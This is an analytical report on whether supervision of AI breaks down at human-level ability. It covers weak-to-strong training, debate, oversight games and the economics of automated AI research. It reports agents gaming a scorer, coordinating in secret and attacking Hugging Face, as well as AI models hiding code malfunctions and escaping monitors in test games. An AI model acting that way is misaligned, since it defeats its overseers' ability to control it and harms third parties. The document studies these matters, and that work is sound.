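These difficulties also arise below human level. A client who hires an ordinary architect has to wait for an earthquake to learn whether the building will withstand one, and a company can approve a disastrous plan from a mediocre consultant. Better systems make the problem worse by producing longer plans and more persuasive reasons for them, but a system could get a bad plan past its supervisors while it was still worse at planning than the best human.

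### Training a student that knows more than its teacher

Supervisors also train systems, usually by rating their answers. If people rate wrong answers highly because they cannot recognise the right ones, a system might learn to imitate human mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong student can do better than its teacher. They could not yet test this with people and a broadly superhuman system, so they used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student.

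The experiment had three stages:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained the large model on those flawed labels.
3. They separately trained the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated the share of the gap between the small model and the perfectly taught large one that the student had closed, which they call the performance gap recovered:

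PGR = (student − teacher) / (perfectly taught student − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the perfectly taught student 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or one half. A PGR of zero means the student was no better than its teacher.

The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model taught by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. With the smallest teacher, the median was only about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised that median to nearly 80% by rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's.

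Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Students could recover over 40% of the gap when their teacher was only a little weaker, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, stronger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language questions they had recovered more. Taking several small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess but brought only small improvements on language questions.

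The worst results came from the task closest to how developers train chatbots, predicting which of several answers people will prefer. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much weaker. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

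Burns and colleagues could measure all this because they had the correct answers. A person supervising a superhuman system could see that it disagreed with her, but not whether the mistake was hers or the system's. When the gap in ability between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. Someone with the correct answers could see when to stop training, but a real supervisor would have to guess.

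A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also finds that the main limits come from the weak teacher and what the training rewards. It recommends a well-calibrated teacher, meaning one that is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. People are often badly calibrated about questions they don't understand, so supervisors of superhuman work would find this hard to achieve.

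### Letting two systems argue

Another proposal is to have two strong systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. A judge who would never find a flaw in a contract herself might recognise it once the opposing lawyer showed her the clause.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For judges that were language models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. This is one of the few experiments with people as the supervisors, but they lacked information rather than ability, since they could have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. A debate can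 more easily show judges a quotation they haven't seen than make up for a lack of mathematical talent.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weak models as the judges. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on other tasks were mixed.

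Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater might make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the mistake. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions a 2025 analysis of when debate still works against such arguments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

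### How success changes as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues come closest to measuring how supervision changes with the gap in ability. The table shows the results in their four games as the language models on both sides improved. It also shows their estimates of how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 Elo points above the initial supervisor in general ability, assuming the best number of intermediate supervisors.

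| Game | What the supervised model tries to do | As models become more capable | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | stay hidden among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | detection improves faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | persuade a judge of the answer it has to defend | judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | hide a malfunction in a computer program | attackers improve faster than checkers | 10.0% |
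| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company | monitors improve, escapers stay about level | 9.4% |

The supervisor's chance of success generally falls as the gap in ability grows. But in debate, the supervisor did little better than guessing between two answers. The pattern in the programming game is less worrying than it looks, because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden malfunction that worked, but no better than weaker models at getting a working one past the checker.

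Engels and colleagues expect sharp changes in the relationship between a model's general ability and its skill at a game, but not at the point where one player overtakes the other. Below some minimum of general ability, a player is hopeless, like a toddler at chess. Above it, skill rises steadily until the player has mastered the game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer, so no system could surpass a supervisor on a task she had fully mastered. But a supervisor could fail suddenly if a task became too hard for her to understand at all, and this could happen before or after the system surpassed her.

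These curves are only weak evidence against a break at parity. The Elo formula assumes that a player's chance of winning changes smoothly with the difference in skill, so a small jump would be easy to miss. The games are also simplified. A model that plays an escaping AI for a few rounds may behave quite differently from one that is trying to escape.

### Chains of supervisors

Engels and colleagues also work out when it helps to use a chain of supervisors, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Suppose checking is easier than escaping, so that a supervisor has an 800-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability. If the system is instead 1,000 points better in general ability, and each of those points is worth one point in the game, a supervisor who faces it directly trails by 200 points and has a 24% chance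 of success.

Adding another system halfway between them creates two contests, each against an opponent 500 points above the supervisor. The supervisor's lead in each is 800 − 500 = 300 points, which gives an 85% chance of winning one contest and a 72% chance of winning both. With six steps, the chance of winning every contest rises to about 86%. Further steps reduce it because each extra contest is another chance to fail.

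A chain of AI supervisors doesn't help if a supervisor has no advantage over a system of equal ability. In that case, a supervisor directly facing a system 1,000 points better succeeds only 0.3% of the time, and splitting the contest into two steps makes success slightly less likely. The argument for chains therefore depends on checking being easier than doing, just as the argument for human supervisors does.

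The calculation also assumes that one successful round of supervision makes a system trustworthy. If the system has only learned to look trustworthy, the remaining rounds depend on an untrustworthy supervisor. People would have to judge whether it is trustworthy at the first step, where it is closest to their own level, or rely on later machines to detect the problem.

### When people do the checking

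People also make mistakes when they supervise. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People often trust AI too much, and can overrule it when it is right.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors but also wrongly overrules 5% of its correct decisions. If the system makes 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, she removes 100 and adds 40, which leaves 140. If the system improves and makes only 40 errors, she removes 20 and adds 48, which leaves 68, so her supervision now increases the number of errors.

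For this reviewer, supervision stops reducing errors once the system makes fewer than about 91 errors per 1,000 decisions. That threshold depends on her two rates, not on how well she or the best human could do the job alone. Her work is still very valuable below the threshold if one of the 20 errors she catches would have killed people and overruling the 48 good decisions only causes delays. But an owner who sees only the total number of errors may well remove her.

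Supervisors can also miss things because they don't look hard enough. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI models supervised other AI agents and could step in while they worked. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with openly available weights, shared the lead with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two also reasoned the most, using about 8,700 and 5,900 tokens (short pieces of text) per check respectively. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored lower, used about 1,000 at its maximum effort. With only five supervisors, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it fits the common experience that diligent junior colleagues can catch mistakes their more brilliant colleagues miss by skimming.

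Extra effort on this scale is much harder for people than for machines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this sort in its production systems. It also reports no known research on how to extend *human* oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated researchers. Most of the methods in this section are therefore still experimental, while the volume of work that needs checking is already growing.

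AI may help improve the methods. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do research on how to keep AI systems safe. This approach is most promising where people can score the results. In a weak-to-strong experiment, for example, an agent could suggest a training method that no person would have thought of, and people could still measure how much of the gap it recovered. They would have more trouble judging a long theoretical argument that some future system will be safe. Supervisors may also be losing a useful source of evidence, since OpenAI has said GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

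### Whether anything breaks at human level

None of these experiments shows supervision suddenly failing at human parity. Stronger students recovered a larger share of the gap on some tasks and a smaller share on others. In the oversight games, success generally fell as the gap in ability between overseer and system grew. Lean can check a proof however clever its author is, while supervisors can fail even with systems well below the best human when results arrive late. On present evidence, supervision is more likely to decline steadily, at very different rates for different tasks, than to break down at the same level of ability for all of them.

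This conclusion is tentative, because hardly any of the experiments could have detected a break at human-level performance. Most use weak models instead of people as supervisors, and the strong models in the early experiments were still worse than expert humans at many of their tasks. These experiments can show what happens when one model surpasses another, but people may fail in other ways. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the strong models in their experiments imitated the errors of small ones. Those strong models had also learned from human writing, which contains many human-level answers. Superhuman knowledge may be harder for a weak supervisor to draw out, because no such examples of it exist.

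Researchers could run the missing experiment in chess by asking players of known strength to judge the advice of an engine that sometimes recommends a bad move and argues for it. They could raise the engine's rating in small steps, from well below each player's to well above it, and use a much stronger engine to identify the bad moves. If supervision breaks down at parity, the share of bad moves each player accepts should jump when the engine's rating is close to that player's own. Including Magnus Carlsen would test what happens as a machine passes the best human. A steady rise in that share would be good evidence against a break in chess, where a bad move often shows within minutes, but much weaker evidence about advice whose effects take ten years to appear.

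## Whether people can still correct and compete with systems better than any of them

After a supervisor finds a fault in an AI system, somebody has to stop the system, change it or withdraw it, and usually no individual can do that alone. No one person could do all the work of correcting a dangerous design fault in an airliner, for example. Investigators find the cause, the manufacturer's engineers design a repair, and a regulator grounds the planes until airlines have fitted it.

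When we ask whether people can correct an AI system, the fair comparison is between that system and an organisation. Organisations outperform any individual at most large tasks. For example, nobody could design and build an airliner alone. An AI system could beat the best person at every task one person can do and still be less capable than the company that built it. By this comparison, the boundary of danger could lie well above the ability of any individual.

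The people in charge of an organisation can also restrain a system more capable than they are, just as General Motors' shareholders can control a company whose cars they couldn't design. To do this, they need evidence that something is wrong and control over something the system depends on. AI systems depend on chips, electricity and buildings, which people still control. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The opponents didn't have to understand AI, but they were blocking future computing capacity, which is easier than switching off a system that businesses already rely on.

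Groups don't always beat individuals, though. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. An organisation gains most when it can divide the work and its members can recognise a good answer once somebody finds it.

### Many copies of a merely competent system

AI developers can also build organisations out of copies of one system. If the system does half as much per hour as a trained professional but can run for 168 hours a week rather than 40, each copy does the work of 2.1 professionals, and ten thousand copies do the work of 21,000. A regulator who compared one copy with one professional hour for hour would rate the system half as good and underestimate what the copies can do together.

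Copies may also be easier to coordinate than people. A team of ten people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 contains 499,500. Human organisations cope by appointing managers and holding meetings, which take up much of everyone's time. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, can read each other's notes in seconds and don't compete for promotion.

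Copies learned from the same data, so they probably share blind spots, which varied groups of people do not. Ten thousand copies may all make the same mistake. Copying therefore lowers the boundary most for work that developers can divide into many parts, each within one copy's ability.

Anthropic already runs AI agents on this scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

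If a person spent an hour on each flagged transcript, Anthropic would need 2,500 full-time reviewers. Instead, it relies on AI for nearly all of this work. That may be sensible, because most flagged transcripts are presumably harmless. But it also means that the organisation correcting these agents consists largely of AI, and the people in it can act only if the monitors select the right 50 cases.

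### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation. But according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

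Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the public learned of the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents' goal had apparently been to understand how the test was scored. A shorter summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) describes work that the agents coordinated over several days to get the scorer to accept cheating.

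There is no good evidence that these agents exceeded every human, even at hacking. Human criminals regularly break into companies, and current models still fall short of the median-human bar that Genewein and colleagues set for AGI. But no individual could have matched the amount of work the agents did. If 700 agents each worked for 24 hours, they put in 16,800 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. Reading the board at one message every ten seconds would have taken a person nearly five working weeks.

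The incident is therefore evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of systems below human level, and that organisations can recover. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI traced it and outsiders reconstructed much of what had happened, although, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. People may not always have this much time to respond. The agents were pursuing a test score, and agents trying to avoid shutdown might have used the same week differently. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

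Outside organisations can help only if they know that a system exists. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected developers or governments to keep more and more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Regulators, rival companies and journalists would then have fewer chances to notice a problem, and the developer might have to correct the system alone. (The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.)

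### Keeping a job when AI is better at everything

People can compete in an economy without being better than AI at anything. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Imagine an economy with one person, one AI system and two products:

| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour |
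|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The AI system is ten times as fast as the person at writing reports and twice as fast at cooking. Each works ten hours a day, and the economy needs 50 meals a day. If the AI cooks, it spends five hours on the meals and writes 50 reports in the other five, while the person writes 10, for a total of 60. If the person cooks all 50 meals, the AI can write reports all day and produce 100.

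The economy gets 40 more reports when the person cooks, even though she is the worse cook, because the AI gives up one report for every meal it makes and she gives up only a fifth of one. In an hour she makes five meals, which saves the AI half an hour, enough time to write five reports. An employer could therefore pay her up to the value of five reports an hour, though she could write only one in that time.

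### When copies are cheap

The person's wage depends on the AI system's time being scarce. Now suppose that anyone can rent another copy for c dollars an hour. A copy cooks twice as fast as she does, so an employer won't pay her more than half of c. For work of any kind,

highest wage = c × (person's output per hour / AI's output per hour)

She will choose the work in which this is highest, which is cooking. If she needs $5 an hour to pay for food and rent, her prospects depend on the price of a copy:

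| Price of an hour of AI | Highest wage for cooking | Highest wage for writing reports |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $4 |
| $10 | $5 | $1 |
| $2 | $1 | $0.20 |

Comparative advantage still holds in the bottom row. She is relatively better at cooking, and an employer would gain by hiring her for 90 cents an hour, but she can't live on that. The economic historian Gregory Clark makes the same point about British working horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Engines replaced them in large numbers after 1900. There was always some wage at which a horse would have been worth employing, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feeding it.

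Passing human level does not cause this collapse, because the AI system was better than the person at both tasks in every row and only its price changed. A worse system could have the same effect. One that cooked only two meals an hour but cost $1 an hour to run would make meals for 50 cents each, which would hold her wage to $2.50.

The price may not fall this far. While chips are scarce, an employer who wants an hour of AI has to outbid everyone else who wants it, and if the others are using it to design medicines, people may still do the cooking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, which pushes the price down, but demand is growing too. Some customers will also pay extra for a person. Magnus Carlsen still earns a living from chess because people want to watch humans play, and the formula doesn't apply to work where customers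 don't accept a machine as a substitute.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People who could no longer earn a living might still live well on pensions, investments or payments from the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues ask what would keep such arrangements in place. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone.

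The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Some of the reasons are formal, such as elections and consumer choice. Others come from these institutions' need for people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore what these people want for long. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, that need disappears, and only the formal controls are left to keep institutions serving people.

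The power of a strike depends on how much the strikers' work is needed. Dockers can stop a country's trade by staying at home if people do all the work in its ports, but if machines do 95% of it, the same strike delays one ship in twenty. The dockers still have the right to strike, but it no longer gives them much bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce each other. Owners of automated companies could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could make it easier to replace more people. A company or country that refused to take part might fall behind its competitors. One professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected the same pressure in AI research once people slow the research down, predicting that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

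Retired people are a counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have a great deal of influence, because they vote and own property. This is good evidence that people can keep power without working, but weaker evidence about a world in which almost nobody works, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and who staff the courts, banks and police that protect everyone's savings. People might also use AI advisers to spot the danger and defend their interests while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case that this could fail, but they rely mostly on historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how quickly influence would decline.

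If they are right, the best human is the wrong comparison for AI, because governments and companies depend on millions of fairly ordinary workers. That dependence could shrink greatly while AI is still worse than the best people at many jobs. It might also last for some time after AI surpasses them, if people remain cheaper or voters insist on human officials.

### How long people could still help a chess engine

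Chess provides some evidence on whether people stop being useful as soon as a machine surpasses the best of them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes a 1998 match in which he and Veselin Topalov each had a computer to help them. It ended in a 3–3 draw, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He also describes a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credits their win to a better process for working with the machines.

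People could still help chess engines after the engines had clearly overtaken them. In a 2014 tournament, engines playing alone won 42 games and teams of people and engines won 53, as Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that year. These totals aren't adjusted for how many of each took part, so they are only rough evidence that the teams were better. If engines gained about 47 rating points a year after 2006, the best were nearly 400 points above Carlsen's record by 2014, and he would have been expected to score about 9% against one of them. Yet people much weaker than Carlsen could apparently still improve an engine's play, for example by noticing which of two engines to trust in a certain kind of position.

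This advantage seems to have disappeared within a few years. In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone reportedly came first and the best human team third. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose a move and may use engines, does little to show when the change happened. Nearly all top-level games are now draws, so players would get much the same results whether they added a little to the engine's play or nothing.

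On this thin evidence, people could still add something to chess engines' play for roughly a decade after engines passed the best human. They could help because they made different mistakes from the engines, until the engines made few mistakes that a person could recognise. In other fields the period could be much shorter, because developers can now improve a system faster than chess programmers could. It could also be much longer in fields such as business, where decisions usually depend on facts that nobody has written down.

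### The last human task in AI research

The disappearance of human help might matter most in AI research, because Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines. The best formal case for a sharp break is based on what happens when a machine speeds up some parts of a job but leaves the others to people.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do a share s of the work in no time at all. People still have to do the rest, so

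speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Days left for people | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | none |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | no limit |

If a research project takes 100 days of human work, automating the first day's work shortens it by 1%. When only two days of human work remain, automating one of them cuts the time in half, and automating the other removes the limit that human work sets on the project's speed. AI's abilities could improve smoothly, one task after another, and research would still speed up sharply as the last human tasks disappeared. This would happen without the change in kind that defenders of a natural boundary need for their argument.

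The boundary concerns only AI research, however, and a system can reach it without surpassing the world's best researcher. It only has to do the remaining tasks well enough that a company no longer waits for people to do them. Research speeds up sharply before that point, because it already runs ten times as fast when people still do a tenth of the work. A law that took effect only once AI had replaced the last researcher would come after most of that speedup.

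Real AI systems take time to do their share. If AI does a task k times as fast as people do, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI automates 99% of the work and does it ten times as fast as people, research goes only about nine times as fast, compared with 100 times if the AI were instant. If the AI's work isn't good enough to use unchecked, a company also needs people to check everything it produces, which adds a human task and reduces the speedup.

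The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. Having Claude write 80% of the code speeds up research less than fivefold, because researchers also do other work. If writing code took 30% of their time and Claude did 80% of it instantly, s in the formula would be 0.24 and research would be only 1.3 times as fast.

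Some people expect humans to keep doing the tasks that need good judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, for a long time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that progress would speed up even then, because most advances between the rare big ideas come from incremental work that Claude already does well. By the formula, the size of the speedup depends on how much of the work requires judgement. If it is 1%, research could still go 100 times as fast.

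### Computing power and experiments

The formula assumes that people do every remaining task, but researchers also spend time waiting for computers. Suppose 30 of the project's 100 days are spent running experiments. If AI does all the human work instantly, the project still takes 30 days, so the speed-up is at most about 3.3 times. Replacing the last researcher then makes hardly any difference, because the project would take only 31 days with one day of human work left.

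Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only about 10% to final training runs for its models. If developers need more experiments to make use of more researchers, a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

They might also find ways to run experiments with less computing time. If better planning halved that time, the project in the example would take 15 days instead of 30, and the speed-up would rise to 6.7 times. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for extra computing power was inconclusive, so nobody knows how much computing power limits the speed-up.

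Computing power can grow as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which AI raises output and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when developers fully automate software research and other sectors automate just 5% of their research. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation spreads fast enough, but that condition assumes much of what sceptics doubt.

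Even an intelligence explosion might not start at a recognisable point. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, describes such an explosion as triggered at a discrete point, in contrast to machines gradually surpassing people at one ability after another. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes one without such a trigger, in which ordinary improvements in AI software help produce further improvements, and dangerous capabilities could still arrive before anyone is ready for them.

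### How much of AI research AI now does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

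If Claude did that 26% instantly and made no difference elsewhere, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up the other work too, but supervising it takes time. Anthropic gave an estimate in a similar range in its August risk report, describing research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

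In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic's staff had given a much higher figure, estimating that AI made them about four times as productive. The two figures are compatible. If AI makes people four times as fast at 60% of the work and no faster at the rest, they finish the whole 1.8 times as fast. The fourfold estimate is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think so, citing a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

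Outsiders have good reason to be careful with all of these numbers. Anthropic built its index from internal records, such as messages between employees, and used its own models to rate them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small. METR also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated, which is what the formula predicts.

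AI systems are getting better at research tasks, though how much better is less clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems must reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Their scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing someone else's result is easier than finding a new one, but researchers used to have to do it themselves.

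### A single speed-up or a continuing acceleration

Research that goes twice as fast is not necessarily accelerating. It may settle at the new pace, or slow down as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens in their model when

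return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third quantity at 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

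Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from Claude models. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right and AI gave no benefit at the start, productivity rose by about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching 15% a point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. The researchers conclude that AI progress isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

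This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The researchers also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If only that number changes, the return to research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

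The acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. AI is best at improving things it can test quickly, such as the speed of code. Suppose a training method has two parts that each cost $50 million, and AI cuts the cost of one to $500,000. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and can't fall much further until AI can improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They think AI progress may speed up in mathematics and programming well before it does in messier work.

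None of the three quantities in their condition refers to the best human. AI could pass the threshold while people still did much of the research, if each new model helped them enough. It could also surpass every researcher and stay below the threshold, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

A company might not notice when it passes the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is 1.1, an improvement of 1% leads to another of 1.1% in the next development cycle, and after ten cycles the effect has grown to 2.6%. If it is 0.9, the effect has shrunk to 0.35% after ten cycles. But after one cycle the difference is only between 1.1% and 0.9%, which is easy to miss on a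 noisy benchmark. Progress can also be fast without this feedback, for example because a company has hired more people. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much developers spend on running AI systems for their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that.

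## What should decide where a prohibition line sits

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour doesn't mark a natural boundary. A car doing 31 is barely more dangerous than one doing 29, and a limit of 28 or 33 would work about as well. Towns still need a number, because more people would drive at 50 without one, and drivers and police would argue about every case. Age limits are arbitrary in the same way. Many countries let people buy alcohol at eighteen, while the United States sets the age at twenty-one.

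A minimum voting age turns away some well-informed seventeen-year-olds and lets in some ignorant adults, but anyone can check a voter's age against a birth certificate, and officials can't easily abuse the rule. A state could instead have officials test whether each person understands politics. Several southern American states used literacy tests for voters until the 1960s, and officials ran them in a way that kept Black citizens from voting.

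An arbitrary point can therefore be a good place for a legal line. This helps people who want to ban AI at human level, because they don't have to prove that anything special happens there. But whether or not danger rises sharply at that point, they have to show that a line there would work better than one elsewhere.

### Criteria that conflict

A regulator choosing a line for AI would want to know:

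- how much harm to expect from systems above the line;
- how much benefit people lose if the line also rules out harmless systems;
- whether people could undo the harm;
- how much time they would have to react;
- how easily testers can tell which side of the line a system is on;
- how easily the people who must obey and enforce the line can agree on it.

The first two are the easiest to compare, at least on paper. Suppose a regulator has three possible lines and somehow knows what each would cost:

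| Line | Yearly harm from systems it permits | Yearly benefit lost from systems it bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 billion | $40 billion | $41 billion |
| Middle | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| High | $50 billion | $2 billion | $52 billion |

The middle line is best, and the regulator can work this out without comparing AI with people at all.

Suppose the middle line also permits systems that have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster from which nobody could recover. The low line costs $16 billion a year more than the middle one, so it becomes the better choice if the disaster would cost more than 1,000 times that, or $16 trillion, which is roughly a seventh of the world's annual output. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would cost far more, so even a small chance of one can outweigh everything else in the table.

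Lawmakers also have a good reason to start with a low line when the evidence is poor, because they can raise it later but can't reverse an extinction. They should still weigh the harm a ban does, which can also be permanent. For example, patients can die before a delayed medicine arrives.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade harm in a way that takes this into account. They rate each event in which people lose control of AI by its severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does limited damage and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They warn that the boundaries between these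 categories aren't exact.

Stix and colleagues also recommend restricting what a system can reach and what its owner permits it to do, partly because researchers don't yet understand which capabilities lead to loss of control. Speed limits also depend on the setting, so the same car may do 70 on a motorway but only 20 outside a school, where it might hit a child. A regulator could permit a system in a sealed laboratory but forbid it to run a power grid.

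### The safety margin

A driver who sees a child run into the road may need a second and a half to react. At 20 metres a second, or about 45 miles an hour, her car travels 30 metres before she touches the brake. Regulators have a similar problem. If they put the legal line exactly where serious harm begins, developers will be past that level by the time anyone has noticed and stopped them. The line has to sit lower, by a distance of

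safety margin = growth rate × (detection delay + response time) + measurement error

The growth rate is how fast the best systems improve on whatever scale the regulators use. The detection delay is the time between a developer crossing the line and the regulators finding out. The response time is how long the regulators then take to make developers stop. The measurement error is how far a test might understate a system's ability.

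Regulators can measure the safety margin on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. The best score on it has been rising by about 15 points a year. If regulators take three months to detect that a model has crossed the line and six months to respond, and the index may be 2 points too low, the margin is 15 × 0.75 + 2 = 13.25, or about 13 points.

Suppose, for illustration, that serious harm began at 167, the score Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Regulators would have had to act when scores reached about 154, close to GPT-5.2's score in December 2025. A government that began its nine months of work when GPT-5.2 came out would have finished as Astra was released.

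Most of this margin comes from the delay. Halving the delay would cut the margin by nearly six points, while halving the measurement error would cut it by only one. If regulators could detect a crossing and respond within three months in total, the margin would shrink to under six points and they could wait until about 161. If they needed eighteen months, or if AI improved twice as fast, the margin would grow to 24.5 points.

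The formula assumes steady growth, which is optimistic if AI is starting to speed up its own development. If the growth rate doubled over the nine months, from 15 points a year to 30, it would average 22.5 and the margin would be about 19.

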